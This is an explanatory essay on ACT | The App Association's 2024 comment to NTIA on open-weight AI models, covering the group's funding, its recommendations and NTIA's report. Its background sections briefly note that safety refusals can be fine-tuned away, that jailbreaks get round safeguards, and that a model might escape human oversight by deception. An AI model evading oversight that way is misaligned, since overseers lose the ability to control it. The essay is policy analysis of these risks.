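# The App Association's 2024 comment to NTIA on open-weight AI models

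## The consultation and the trade association that answered it

On 27 March 2024, ACT | The App Association, a Washington trade group for small and medium-sized technology companies, sent the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) a six-page comment on AI models that anyone can download. NTIA, the part of the US Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, had asked for public comments for a report on what, if anything, the government should do about such models. The association wanted oversight in proportion to risk and no blanket rules. NTIA's report, published that July, advised against restrictions for the time being.

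### Model weights and their release

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a very large number of calculations. The model's weights are the numbers that determine the results of those calculations. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running the model on many examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. The model's design and the choice of data also matter, but once training is over, anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

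Many of the best-known models of early 2024, including the one behind ChatGPT, were closed. Their developers kept the weights private and offered the models only through a website or a programming interface, so users could send inputs and receive outputs but could not access the weights. Other developers, including Meta and Mistral, put the weights of some models online for download, making them open-weight models. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that came out of the consultation, describes three consequences of such a release.

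People outside the company can change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data, such as text in a language that the original data lacked. They can also merge two models, or prune one to make it smaller, without new data. These changes take far less skill, money and computing power than building a model from nothing, and NTIA expected the gap to widen. They are just as easy for people with bad intentions, who can take a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, fine-tune the refusals away and pass the altered model on. Closed models are vulnerable too, because users find "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round the safeguards) and some companies offer fine-tuning through their own interfaces. Still, NTIA judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

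The developer also permanently loses the ability to withdraw access to the model or moderate how people use it. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the files down, but anyone who has already downloaded them can keep sharing them. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party can shut down.

Finally, users can run the model on their own machines or on rented ones. A hospital or a bank can then use it without sending records to the developer, but the developer also cannot see misuse. A very large or heavily used model is more likely to run in a commercial data centre, where a legal takedown request has a better chance of working.

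Developers can release models with different degrees of openness. They can publish the weights but keep the code and training data private, give the weights to vetted researchers before releasing them to everyone, or attach a licence that forbids certain uses, though such terms can be hard to enforce. The association drew on these distinctions in its comment.

### The order behind the consultation

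President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to gather views from companies, academics and civil society on models with widely available weights, and to send the president a report on the benefits and risks, with recommendations on policy and regulation. The Secretary was to act through the head of NTIA and consult the Secretary of State.

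The section covered only "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is one that its developer has trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The order's category is narrower. A dual-use model has at least tens of billions of parameters (for practical purposes, weights) and works across a wide range of contexts. Generally it has learned by self-supervision, that is, by predicting parts of its own training data, without labels from people. Above all, it performs very well at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy, or public health and safety, or someone could easily modify it so that it does. The order has three examples of the danger:

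- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, produce, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks on a wide range of targets, through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws;
- escaping human control or oversight by deception or obfuscation.

A model stays inside the definition even if the developer ships it with safeguards against these uses. That seems right, given how easily fine-tuning removes safeguards. The definition also doesn't depend on whether the weights are public, so it can include closed models and usually excludes small open-weight ones. NTIA nonetheless shortened "dual use foundation models with widely available weights" to "open foundation models" in its consultation, and the association asked it to be careful with that shorthand.

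NTIA could recommend that the government restrict open-weight models, but a binding rule would have had to come from Congress or an agency with the power to make one. NTIA (2024) used the phrase "policy recommendations" when it announced the finished report on 30 July. Because NTIA's role was advisory, commenters had less at stake and less leverage. An agency that makes a rule must respond to significant comments or risk losing in court, but NTIA did not have to respond to any.

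### The Request for Comment

NTIA published its questions in the Federal Register (2024), the government's daily journal, on 26 February and asked for answers by 27 March. In its introduction, it wrote that small businesses, universities and underfunded entrepreneurs were already building on open models, and that these models could weaken a few large developers' control of the market. It also raised the risks of misuse, weak oversight and unclear accountability, and warned that a lack of monitoring might worsen harms such as fake intimate images and mass disinformation.

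NTIA asked nine numbered questions with 39 lettered sub-questions. It began with definitions, conceding that neither "open" nor "widely available" had a settled meaning. It asked whether to define wide availability by the number of recipients and, if so, whether the threshold should be 10,000 or a million, and how long open models take to match closed ones. It then asked how the risks of public weights compare with those of closed models and other software, and what benefits public weights might have for competition, research, safety and national security.

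The next questions were technical. NTIA asked whether releasing the training data or code along with the weights changes the risks or benefits, which tests could help assess the risks of a release, and whether anyone can regain control of weights already released. It then asked about legal and business matters, including licences, competition and how far open-source software is a useful precedent. The longest question, with ten parts, was about governance. It covered the government's role in setting risk metrics and standards or restricting weights, the duties of hosting services such as Hugging Face and GitHub, and cooperation with other countries. NTIA also asked how to make decisions that would last, and whether training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a good long-term measure of risk. The executive order used a cutoff of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.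 Finally, NTIA asked for comments on anything it had missed.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Multi-Association NTIA Comment Extension Request* (2024), a letter of 14 March, objected to the short 30-day comment period and asked for at least 60 more days. The Chamber, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Enterprise Cloud Coalition signed it. A 60-day extension would have moved the deadline to late May, with the report to the president due in late July. The App Association did not sign the letter, and it filed on the original deadline. NTIA received 332 comments in all.

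The proceeding has two docket numbers. The Commerce Department's own number, 240216-0052, appears at the top of the notice and on the association's comment. The four industry bodies used NTIA-2023-0009, the number on Regulations.gov, the website where the public files and reads comments.

NTIA had also asked commenters to mark which numbered question each answer addressed. The association instead arranged its comment under its own headings, so readers have to match its points to NTIA's questions by subject.

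### Whom the association speaks for

In the comment, ACT (2024) describes its members as entrepreneurs, innovators and independent developers in the "global app ecosystem" but doesn't say how many there are. Five years earlier, its president, Morgan Reed, told a House subcommittee that the group had about 5,000 members, which were small and mid-sized software and connected-device companies around the world (Reed, 2019). The group is now called the Association for Competitive Technology.

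ACT's question-and-answer page says membership is open only to firms below the US small-business threshold for their industry or the OECD's threshold for small and medium-sized enterprises, whichever is more generous. For instance, a custom programming firm with $35 million a year in revenue can join if it has fewer than 250 employees. Larger companies can only be sponsors. The association publishes a sample of its members but no full list, saying that members have a right to privacy and might face attacks from people who oppose its positions.

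That may be a fair reason, but outsiders still cannot check how the members arrived at a position. ACT nonetheless attributes one to them, writing that it built consensus on AI governance across its community of small businesses and that the policy principles appended to the comment are the result. Those principles date from 2021, with later updates, and never mention model weights, so any agreement behind them concerns AI policy in general. The association offers no survey of members and no member's experience to support its views on open-weight models.

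ACT values the "ecosystem" it represents at about $1.8 trillion and credits it with 6.1 million American jobs, citing its own 2020 report in a footnote. But that report, *State of the U.S. App Economy* (2020), gives figures of $1.7 trillion and 5.9 million. The numbers in the comment come from a later edition, *State of the App Economy*, which uses data from 2022. ACT (2026), a Supreme Court brief in an unrelated case, credits them to that edition. The error is small and looks like an old footnote that nobody updated.

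The $1.8 trillion figure measures the whole industry in which the association's members work, not the members alone. The "app economy" in the later edition includes device manufacturers, operating-system developers, app stores and advertising networks as well as app developers. It also includes Apple and Google, neither of which could join the association as a member. The same edition counts 770,000 small businesses in the app economy. Reed reported roughly 5,000 members, not all of them American. Even if they all were, they would equal less than one percent of the 770,000.

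### Who pays for it

Members pay nothing because sponsors cover the cost, and the largest known sponsor is Apple. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Flexes Muscle as Quiet Power Behind App Group* (19 September 2022) reported that the "vast majority" of the association's funding came from Apple. Four former employees, who asked for anonymity, told Bloomberg that Apple played a dominant role behind the scenes in shaping the group's policy positions.

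The association disputed Apple's influence but confirmed much of the reported funding. It told Gizmodo the same month that Apple had supplied more than half of its sponsorship revenue in 2020. That revenue was an estimated $9 million. Bloomberg's sources put Apple's share far above half. The association replied that Apple is a sponsor, not a member, and that members have driven the policy agenda since 1998. Its executives had told Bloomberg that they consider Apple's views on policy but take no direction from the company.

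Critics cited occasions when the association sided with Apple on issues that divide Apple and developers. Krista Brown of the American Economic Liberties Project, an antitrust advocacy group, told Gizmodo that the association had taken positions that hurt the developers it claims to speak for. One case Gizmodo cited was *Apple v. Pepper*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people who buy iPhone apps may sue Apple under antitrust law. Reed said he was "extremely disappointed" with the outcome. His reaction is evidence that the association agreed with Apple, but it does not establish who persuaded whom, and app developers could have had their own reasons to dislike the ruling.

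Ben Lovejoy, in 9to5Mac's *App Association sponsorship claimed to give Apple undue influence without membership*, thought Bloomberg's account rested on a misunderstanding. He wrote that Apple openly sponsored one project, on the licensing of patents that technical standards require, alongside Cisco, Intel and Microsoft. Lovejoy is right that the sponsorship was no secret. But the association itself admitted that Apple provided more than half of its sponsorship revenue, which is hard to reconcile with Apple being one of several sponsors of a single project.

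The tie has lasted, as Apple lists ACT | The App Association among the trade associations to which it "belonged" in 2025, though the association would use a more precise word. The confirmed share, however, is for 2020, four years before the comment. In 2022, the association declined to discuss more recent finances until its tax filings came out.

The funding bears mainly on the association's claim to speak for small developers. Because the association drew most of its sponsorship from Apple, one of the world's largest companies, and outsiders cannot inspect its membership, its comment is weak evidence of what small developers want. The comment names no sponsors, and NTIA had not asked commenters to disclose their funding. The reporting on the funding appeared a year and a half before the consultation closed, so it cannot show that Apple influenced what the association wrote about open-weight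 models. The sponsorship also does not make the association's arguments about risk or licensing any better or worse.

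## What the association asked NTIA to do

Brian Scarpelli, the association's senior global policy counsel, signed the comment. He introduced the association, described AI in general, made a short case for open-weight models, and then gave seven recommendations. Several are sensible on their own, but some conflict with each other, and he offered very little evidence for any of them.

### The case for open weights

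ACT spends two sentences on the benefits of open models. It agrees with NTIA that they can support competition, innovation and transparency. It adds that models with public weights can benefit from a "feedback loop" between users and developers, which makes it easier and cheaper to improve features and to find and reduce risks.

Scarpelli doesn't explain the loop, but a user might, for example, find that a model handles Portuguese invoices badly, fine-tune it and publish the result, which the original developer could then build into its next release at little cost. A security researcher could do the same with a flaw. However, this depends on people choosing to report back, because the developer of an open-weight model can't see how others use it. The developer of a closed model can, and can fix the model for everyone at once. The association says open weights help people find risks, and they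 may well, but it doesn't mention that they also make it harder to get a fix to every user.

The association concedes that fully closed models may be better for protecting intellectual property, and that open-source licences "cannot actively prevent malfeasance". It thinks such licences can still help by harmonising terminology and documentation, even though a software licence doesn't cover every component of an AI model. It says the market, not government, should develop licences for open models, but gives no reason.

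The market had already produced varied licence terms. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford policy brief, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) noted that Meta restricted the use of its Llama 2 model by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, while other developers' licences ruled out particular uses. The standard definition of open-source software permits neither kind of restriction. A small developer who combines components under several such licences has to work out whether the terms are compatible. NTIA had asked about this problem and whether standard terms would help. Government might handle it worse than the market would, but the association needed to argue that.

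NTIA's request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, invited "relevant facts". The association supplied none about its members' use of open models. It described no member's experience, gave no cost figures and cited no survey. Its one market forecast, that AI would be worth $126 billion by 2025, comes from a June 2017 McKinsey report, published more than five years before ChatGPT was released.

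The association could have used better evidence. In its comment, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) cited its own 2023 report on small businesses' use of technology. The association cited the Stanford brief, but only for a chart. In that brief, Bommasani and colleagues reported that open developers scored an average of 20 percentage points higher than closed ones on a 2023 transparency index, and that open models are often cheaper for small businesses. They mainly examined marginal risk, which is how much open weights add to the risks already posed by closed models and older technologies such as search engines, and they found little evidence of it in most areas. The association didn't use that finding, which was probably the best argument available against restrictions.

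### Which models and which harms

The association's first recommendation was that NTIA should stop sorting models into "open" and "closed". Openness is a matter of degree, it argued, so any hard line would be arbitrary. The chart it borrowed from Bommasani and colleagues has seven levels of access:

1. nobody outside the company can use the model (Google DeepMind's Flamingo);
2. the public can use it through a website (Inflection's Pi);
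3. developers can use it through a programming interface (GPT-4);
4. developers can also fine-tune it through the interface (GPT-3.5);
5. anyone can download the weights (Llama 2);
6. anyone can download the weights, data and code, with restrictions on use (BLOOM);
7. anyone can download all of these without such restrictions (GPT-NeoX).

NTIA needed little persuading, as its request had already described "gradients" of openness and cited the same brief. SIIA, the software trade group that had asked for more time, made the same point in its comment. A gradient can still have meaningful dividing lines, and Bommasani and colleagues drew one between levels four and five, where the developer loses control over use. They also warned against basing regulation on weights alone, since a hostile group with the data and code could train a similar model.

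The association was more persuasive when it asked NTIA not to treat "dual-use foundation model" and "open foundation model" as synonyms. An open model with seven billion parameters that sorts customer emails is too small to meet the executive order's definition of dual-use. If NTIA confused the two terms, a later rule for dangerous models could unintentionally cover the email model. The association therefore wanted NTIA to limit its report to models that meet the definition.

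Second, the association recommended that NTIA address harms that are "demonstrable and systemic". It said NTIA should concentrate on high-risk situations where clear evidence exists, for example in health and safety, and should not base policy on "remote edge use cases or hypotheticals". The association didn't elaborate, but it was presumably worried that precautions against hypothetical harms would burden small firms.

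Together, these two requests would have limited NTIA's report to the order's models and to well-evidenced harms, leaving the agency little to study. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the best-documented harms from open models were sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. People made these with open image generators, which take far less computing power to train than large language models and mostly had too few parameters to meet the order's definition. The evidence was much weaker at the time for the dangers the order does name, such as help with biological weapons.

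### Capability, size and the order's definition

The association's third recommendation was to scale oversight to potential harm rather than adopt one-size-fits-all rules, using NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) as a model. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and it advises them to put the most effort into the systems that pose the highest risk in their context. For example, a tool that drafts advertisements needs less checking than one that advises on medication.

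NIST's framework is hard to reconcile with the association's dislike of hypotheticals. NIST defines risk as the likelihood of an event combined with the size of its consequences, so an unlikely disaster can still be a large risk. It recommends tracking emergent risks, and cautions that a risk nobody can measure properly isn't necessarily low. Where a system presents catastrophic risks, NIST says development and deployment should stop until people can manage the risks. An agency that followed this advice would have to examine at least some of the scenarios the association wanted to leave out.

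The framework also doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. NIST deliberately leaves that to organisations, industries and policymakers, so two agencies could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same weights. Oversight in proportion to use works well for a finished product, but it is harder to apply to open weights, because a developer has to decide whether to release them before knowing what people will do with them.

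The association applied the same approach to the phrase "widely available", which NTIA had considered defining by a number of recipients. ACT proposed no number and wrote that the definition should reflect the harms of "the relevant use case(s)". ACT seems to have confused how many people can get a file with what they could do with it. Under its approach, the same weights on the same website might be widely available for one purpose but not for another. Defining availability by distribution and testing for harm separately would have been simpler.

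The association wrote that more training compute does not necessarily make a model more dangerous, and that thresholds should "primarily consider the capabilities of the model". It added that training data, evaluation metrics and deployment guidelines can also change a model's risks.

The association criticised training compute as a measure, but it wanted NTIA to keep to the order's definition, which includes a parameter count. A parameter count is even cruder, because training compute also reflects the amount of training data. A small model that was very good at finding software flaws for attackers would fall outside the definition.

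The two requests can be partly reconciled. The definition also includes a capability test, and the association wrote "primarily", which allows size as a first filter. The association could also say that the definition sets the scope of one report, while any future rules should be based on capability. Even so, the report would leave out small but dangerous models. NTIA had asked whether it should consider models outside the definition, and anyone who thinks capability matters most should probably have said yes.

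Capability is also harder to measure than compute. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but someone has to test the finished model to learn what it can do. NIST acknowledged in 2023 that experts had no consensus on reliable ways to measure AI risk. The association named no suitable tests and didn't discuss who would pay for them, although testing could be expensive for a small firm that publishes a model.

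### Shared responsibility and a medical app

In its fourth recommendation, the association asked NTIA to promote shared responsibility across the AI value chain, which includes everyone who builds, adapts, distributes, deploys or uses a system. It said that those with the knowledge and ability to reduce a risk should have "appropriate incentives" to do so, and that small companies benefit from understanding how risk and liability are distributed.

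Suppose that a firm of ten people downloads an open-weight language model, fine-tunes it on clinical guidelines and sells an app that answers patients' questions about their medicines. A clinic offers the app to its patients. Several things could go wrong:

| Problem | Who could prevent the harm |
|---|---|
| The original training data contained an outdated dose, and the app repeats it. | The developer, by checking or documenting the data; the firm, by testing the app's answers on doses |
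| Fine-tuning weakens the model's safeguards, and the app gives dangerous advice about overdoses. | The firm, by repeating the safety tests after fine-tuning |
| The firm tested the app only for adults, and the clinic offers it to parents of small children. | The clinic, by following the instructions; the firm, by making the limits clear |
| The developer discovers a serious fault after the release. | The developer, by publishing a warning and new weights; the firm, by replacing its copy |

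The association's principle works well when one party has both knowledge and control, as the firm does with its own fine-tuning. The outdated dose is a harder case, because the developer is better placed to know what the training data contained, while the firm knows what the app is for. NIST considers a similar case, in which a company deploys someone else's pre-trained model and may not recognise that its use brings new risks. It concludes that everyone involved shares responsibility, but a court would still have to decide who pays.

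The association doesn't specify what it means by "incentives", which could be liability, insurance, legal protection for firms that follow a standard, or fear of a bad reputation. It also doesn't say whether an injured patient should be able to sue the original developer, or whether the firm could recover its losses from that developer. Open licences commonly supply a model "as is", without a warranty, which could leave the firm to cover most of the losses. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that some closed developers already protected their customers against copyright claims, so a small firm that chose open weights might give up some protection.

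Making the open developer liable would help the firm in this case, but it might also discourage developers from releasing weights at all. Bommasani and colleagues made this argument in the brief the association cited, reasoning that liability for later use exposes open developers to severe risk because they can't control what others do with their models. Small app firms could therefore end up with either too little protection or too few models to build on. The association, which represents these firms, could have told NTIA which outcome they feared more.

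ACT goes slightly further in the principles appended to its comment. It wants policymakers to encourage developers to follow rigorous procedures and to let them document their methods and results. It also wants companies that offer consumer AI to describe its intended uses and risks truthfully. Good documentation would help the firm in the example. But the association calls only for more research on when transparency should be mandatory, and it warns that compliance rules must not undercut trade secrets. A developer could cite that warning to avoid disclosing information about its training data.

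The association made one practical proposal under this heading, a mechanism for sharing best practices and timely warnings of threats, like the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) in cybersecurity. (Scarpelli called them "Information Security and Analysis Centers".) These centres collect and analyse threat information and pass it to the operators of critical infrastructure, according to the National Council of ISACs, which coordinates 28 organisations. A similar body for AI could warn the medical-app firm about a fault even if the model's developer had never heard of the firm. This is probably the best idea in the comment, because it would strengthen the weak part of the feedback loop.

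The association wanted firms to be able to share such information without liability. In cybersecurity, that protection depends on a law, so NTIA could have recommended an equivalent for AI but could not have created one. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a stopgap measure kept the cybersecurity protection in force only until 11 December 2026.

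The federal government has since pursued similar ideas, though nothing connects them to the association's comment. Cybersecurity Dive reported that President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an "AI-ISAC" to share information on AI security threats. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the administration set up a group in which AI developers, including makers of open-source models, share information on software vulnerabilities with essential services. Both efforts are about security, so they probably wouldn't cover a wrong dose in a medical app.

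### Standards, federal agencies and foreign rules

The fifth recommendation was to rely on international consensus standards for managing risk. The association called NIST's approach "optimal" and noted that deferring to international standards would fit the US government's strategy on standards for new technologies. It could have added that a small exporter would rather meet one standard than a different one in each country. NIST's framework borrows definitions from international standards, and NIST planned to keep aligning it with them, but the framework is an American document. It also has no specific test for whether a developer should release a model's weights.

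Sixth, the association wanted NTIA's recommendations to be consistent with other federal work, above all that of the US AI Safety Institute, a new body at NIST for testing advanced AI. One reason for such coordination, according to the appended principles, is that existing laws against unfair or deceptive business practices already apply to AI, and new powers or agencies could overlap awkwardly with them. But the institute was only a few months old in March 2024, so it had produced little for NTIA to be consistent with. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

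The last recommendation was to promote risk-based rules abroad, including through agreements with other governments. ACT complained that AI developers already faced "top-down and one-size-fits-all mandates" that substantially impeded their work, but it didn't name a country or a law. The obvious candidate was the European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved two weeks earlier. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the act appeared to exempt open models trained with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The EU also calls its law risk-based, so the association needed to explain which foreign rules it objected to.

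### Whether to restrict weights

The association never told NTIA outright that the government should not restrict model weights, though other commenters did. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), for example, urged policymakers not to restrict them, arguing that restrictions would not reduce risk and would slow innovation and weaken competition.

ACT wrote that it supported relying on international standards for "supporting or restricting the availability of foundation model weights". The quoted words come from NTIA's question about what role the government should have, and Scarpelli may have just copied them into his answer. But he would probably have removed "restricting" if ACT were firmly opposed to restrictions.

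The association's position could fairly be called "light-touch", though it didn't use that phrase. It wanted licence terms left to the market, evidence of harm before any rules, and oversight modelled on a voluntary framework. These requests make restrictions less likely but don't rule them out. For example, if tests showed that a particular model made it much easier to produce a biological weapon, a ban on publishing its weights could meet the association's request that restrictions be proportionate to the risk and based on capability.

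The association's principle of shared responsibility could lead to the same result. A person who wants to build a weapon won't respond to the incentives that work on a clinic or an app firm, and the developer can't recall the weights once they are public. The developer can therefore best prevent the harm before release, and an "appropriate incentive" might be a rule against releasing that model. The association didn't discuss a case like this, so officials could have cited its comment to support either leaving open models alone or restricting the most dangerous ones.

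## What NTIA concluded and what has happened since

In its July 2024 report, NTIA advised the government not to restrict open-weight models yet, but to monitor them and prepare to act if the risks grew. Working out how officials would know when to act was difficult, because nobody can take weights back once they are public.

### The test for marginal risk

NTIA assessed only marginal risks and benefits, and commenters generally agreed with this approach. To count as marginal, a risk or benefit had to meet three conditions:

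1. It is greater for dual-use models with open weights than for dual-use models with closed weights.
2. It is greater for dual-use models than for other technologies, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the order's definition.
3. It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those that developers have already released.

The last condition matters mostly for proposals to restrict weights, since a restriction can do little about files that people have already downloaded.

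Suppose a company wants to release the weights of a model that writes convincing phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords. If closed models or an older open model already write them just as readily, keeping the new weights private would barely reduce the number of such emails. The risk is real, but releasing the weights would add little to it, so the marginal risk is small. NTIA cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another unsafe one.

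It is hard to show that any risk passes this test because researchers mostly study models already released, and their results are little help in predicting what the next release will add. NTIA admitted that researchers might therefore prove a serious danger only after the dangerous weights were public. NTIA designed much of its plan to address this problem, which is the main weakness of waiting for evidence.

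The comparison with smaller models was also a problem. NTIA took the order's "tens of billions of parameters" to mean at least ten billion, which excluded the open image generators behind the best-documented harms. Strictly speaking, those harms fail the test. NTIA sensibly discussed them anyway, but it had to extrapolate from models outside its remit.

NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, offered more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet did. It thought future models might, especially if developers trained them on confidential data or made them much better at multi-step reasoning. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which may be a bigger obstacle than information.

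### Three options and a conclusion

One of the three policies NTIA considered was to restrict the weights of some dual-use models, through a ban on publishing them, export controls, licences, or a rule that developers widen access in stages. This could keep a model trained on biological data away from people who want to make a weapon, and make it harder for hostile countries to build military systems on American models. But restrictions would hamper outside research, including safety research, and might drive investment and talent abroad. They would also achieve little if other countries let their developers publish similar models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have found for open-source software.

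Alternatively, the government could monitor the models and build its ability to respond. Officials would gain time to hire experts and could later target specific risks, while the public kept the benefits of open weights. But monitoring costs the government money, and reporting duties are costly for companies, especially small ones. Compulsory disclosures could also expose trade secrets. NTIA also warned that a badly run programme might spend public funds without reducing risk much.

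The remaining option was to accept openness, or promote it through subsidies, government purchasing or favourable rules. This would burden developers least and could help small businesses and academics. It would also leave the government less able to foresee risks, and might make those risks worse. If someone published a model that could create new biological or cyber threats, anyone from a foreign state to an amateur could use it.

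NTIA chose monitoring. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to determine definitively either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It added that a ban at that point would cut off some of the evidence needed to decide. NTIA also borrowed from the option of promoting openness by suggesting subsidies and research funding for open models.

On the day the report came out, FedScoop's *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks* called it "ultimately inconclusive" on whether restrictions were needed, while NTIA announced that it was "embracing openness". Both descriptions are fair, because the evidence was inconclusive but NTIA still had to choose a policy in the meantime, and it put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted restrictions. It wrote that the government should consider intervening once marginal risks "substantially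 outweigh" marginal benefits. Given the same evidence, someone more worried about irreversible releases could have asked developers to show that a release was safe.

### The monitoring plan

The plan has three steps: collect evidence, evaluate it, and act on it if necessary.

NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence by standardising tests and audits of foundation models and encouraging developers to accept them. It said the government should make audits and disclosures compulsory where appropriate and where an agency had the legal power to do so. NTIA was particularly interested in closed models that were ahead of the best open ones, because they give an early indication of what open models will be able to do. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models need testing before their developers publish the weights.

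Officials would then keep a portfolio of risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, they would choose indicators to watch, thresholds that should prompt a decision, and possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as how well AI agents can manipulate their surroundings, or social, such as how many people have adopted a system.

NTIA thought training compute and similar numbers were useful as a first filter but would go out of date. It pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with eight billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. Only the Llama 2 model was large enough to meet the order's definition.

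If a risk crossed its threshold, the government could restrict access. The strictest measure would keep a model from the public altogether. A milder one would let people use the model through its developer's website but not download it. NTIA said such restrictions should require significant evidence. It also said other measures would often work better, such as controls on dangerous materials, better email filters or stricter moderation of online platforms.

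In an appendix, NTIA showed how this might work for the risk that AI enables more people to make a weapon. The two indicators in its example are how much specialist education a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to get. A grid lists possible responses for each combination.

For a person with a relevant master's degree who can buy the materials from a specialist supplier without legal restrictions, the grid recommends that the government consider restricting either the relevant class of models or the materials. If buyers and sellers of the materials already need licences, the grid recommends no action for the same person and model. But if the model is good enough to help an average member of the public, the grid recommends restricting models even when the materials are heavily regulated.

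NTIA meant the grid only as an illustration and left the actual thresholds to specialists. It is still the clearest part of the plan because it makes officials say in advance what would change their minds. It also shows that the case for restricting a model can depend on laws unrelated to AI.

The plan needed staff and money that the government lacked. NTIA acknowledged that the United States could not effectively monitor and respond to many of these risks. It addressed most of its recommendations to the federal government as a whole, so no single agency was clearly responsible for carrying them out.

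### The policymaking runway

NTIA's best answer to the problem of late evidence was the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between when a capability appears in a leading closed model and when it appears in an open-weight one. If testers find that a closed model can do something dangerous, officials have until open developers catch up to decide whether to restrict the release of similar weights, because a restriction may be pointless after that.

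Commenters disagreed about how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. The report's chapter *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* gives their estimates in a note. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half from benchmark scores. Unlearn.AI, a company that applies AI to clinical trials, said six months to a year, but expected longer delays in specialised fields.

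Stability AI, which publishes open models, thought the gap was shrinking. An open model had taken about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, but Llama 2 had taken about eight months to rival GPT-3.5. Meta said no general estimate was possible. EleutherAI, a non-profit that releases open models, also thought the lag was hard to predict, because progress on open models depends on funding that a few wealthy backers can withdraw.

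The figures are rough because these commenters were measuring different things and some of them published open models themselves. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones, a shorter gap than any of the commenters estimated.

Three months gives a government little time to respond. NTIA's consultation and report alone had a 270-day deadline. If an agency started a similar process when a dangerous capability appeared in a closed model, it would probably finish long after open models had the capability too. This time is therefore useful only if officials have already chosen their thresholds and responses. An average across benchmarks may also be misleading about any particular danger, because open models could catch up faster in hacking than in biology, for example.

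### What open weights do for small firms

NTIA found that open weights help small firms build products but probably do little to help them compete with the leading AI developers.

Training a leading model is expensive. NTIA cited a cost of about $100 million for GPT-4 and calculated that Meta would spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024. A startup that downloads a model's weights avoids the training cost and per-use fees to a developer, though it still has to pay for computers to run the model. It can build products such as chatbots or legal analysis tools with less risk that a large developer will cut off its access to protect a competing product.

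NTIA took much of this from comments. Engine, a group that represents startups, wrote that openness spares them the most expensive parts of building a model, so they can spend their limited resources on what makes their product different. RAND, a research organisation, made a similar point and argued that small companies could then compete with large ones in adapting models to particular businesses. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said open alternatives make it cheaper to switch suppliers. Intel thought open models let startups build prototypes quickly without much capital.

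RAND was more cautious about competition across the whole market. It said the outcome would depend on how much open models cost to develop, how they perform against closed ones, and whether large companies can fine-tune and run them more cheaply than small companies. Engine noted that documentation and licence terms affect how useful an open model is to a startup. The Alliance for Trust in AI doubted that weights alone would let users do much more, because running and modifying a large model is difficult.

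NTIA expected open weights to change little at the frontier. Training a leading model still requires huge amounts of computing power, as well as data, skilled staff and money, and open weights provide none of these. NTIA saw a risk that open models would make the market look more competitive than it is, with many firms selling AI products while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and talent behind them. A large company can also release an open model to make its own technology the standard and push out rivals.

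The distinction is convincing, and the favorable part matters more to a small app firm, which wouldn't be training a rival to GPT-4 anyway. But the evidence is weaker than the reasoning. The passages NTIA quoted from Engine and RAND explain why startups should save money but don't measure how much any of them saved. Several other commenters had a commercial interest in the answer, including Intel, which sells chips that run these models.

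### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. NTIA had already delivered its report, so the revocation did not undo its work. But the report had been written for a president who had since left office, and it used a definition from the revoked order.

The new administration was friendlier to open models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left developers to decide whether to release their weights but told the federal government to create a supportive environment for those who did. It argued that open models help startups, academics and organisations with sensitive data, and that American ones could become a global standard. It also directed NTIA to bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models, which the App Association's members might welcome. The plan was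 close to the option of promoting openness that NTIA had declined a year earlier, although it also called for the government to test advanced AI for national security risks.

Security became more prominent in 2026. In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets the government access certain models up to 30 days before release. Ramkumar (2026) described the resulting framework in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, citing people familiar with it. Developers would voluntarily submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking and cybersecurity abilities for testing. American open-weight models would be exempt.

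The exemption might not last. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open models could still face review if their capabilities advanced sharply. About a week later, PYMNTS said in *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) that the White House was reportedly preparing to include powerful open-weight models in the testing.

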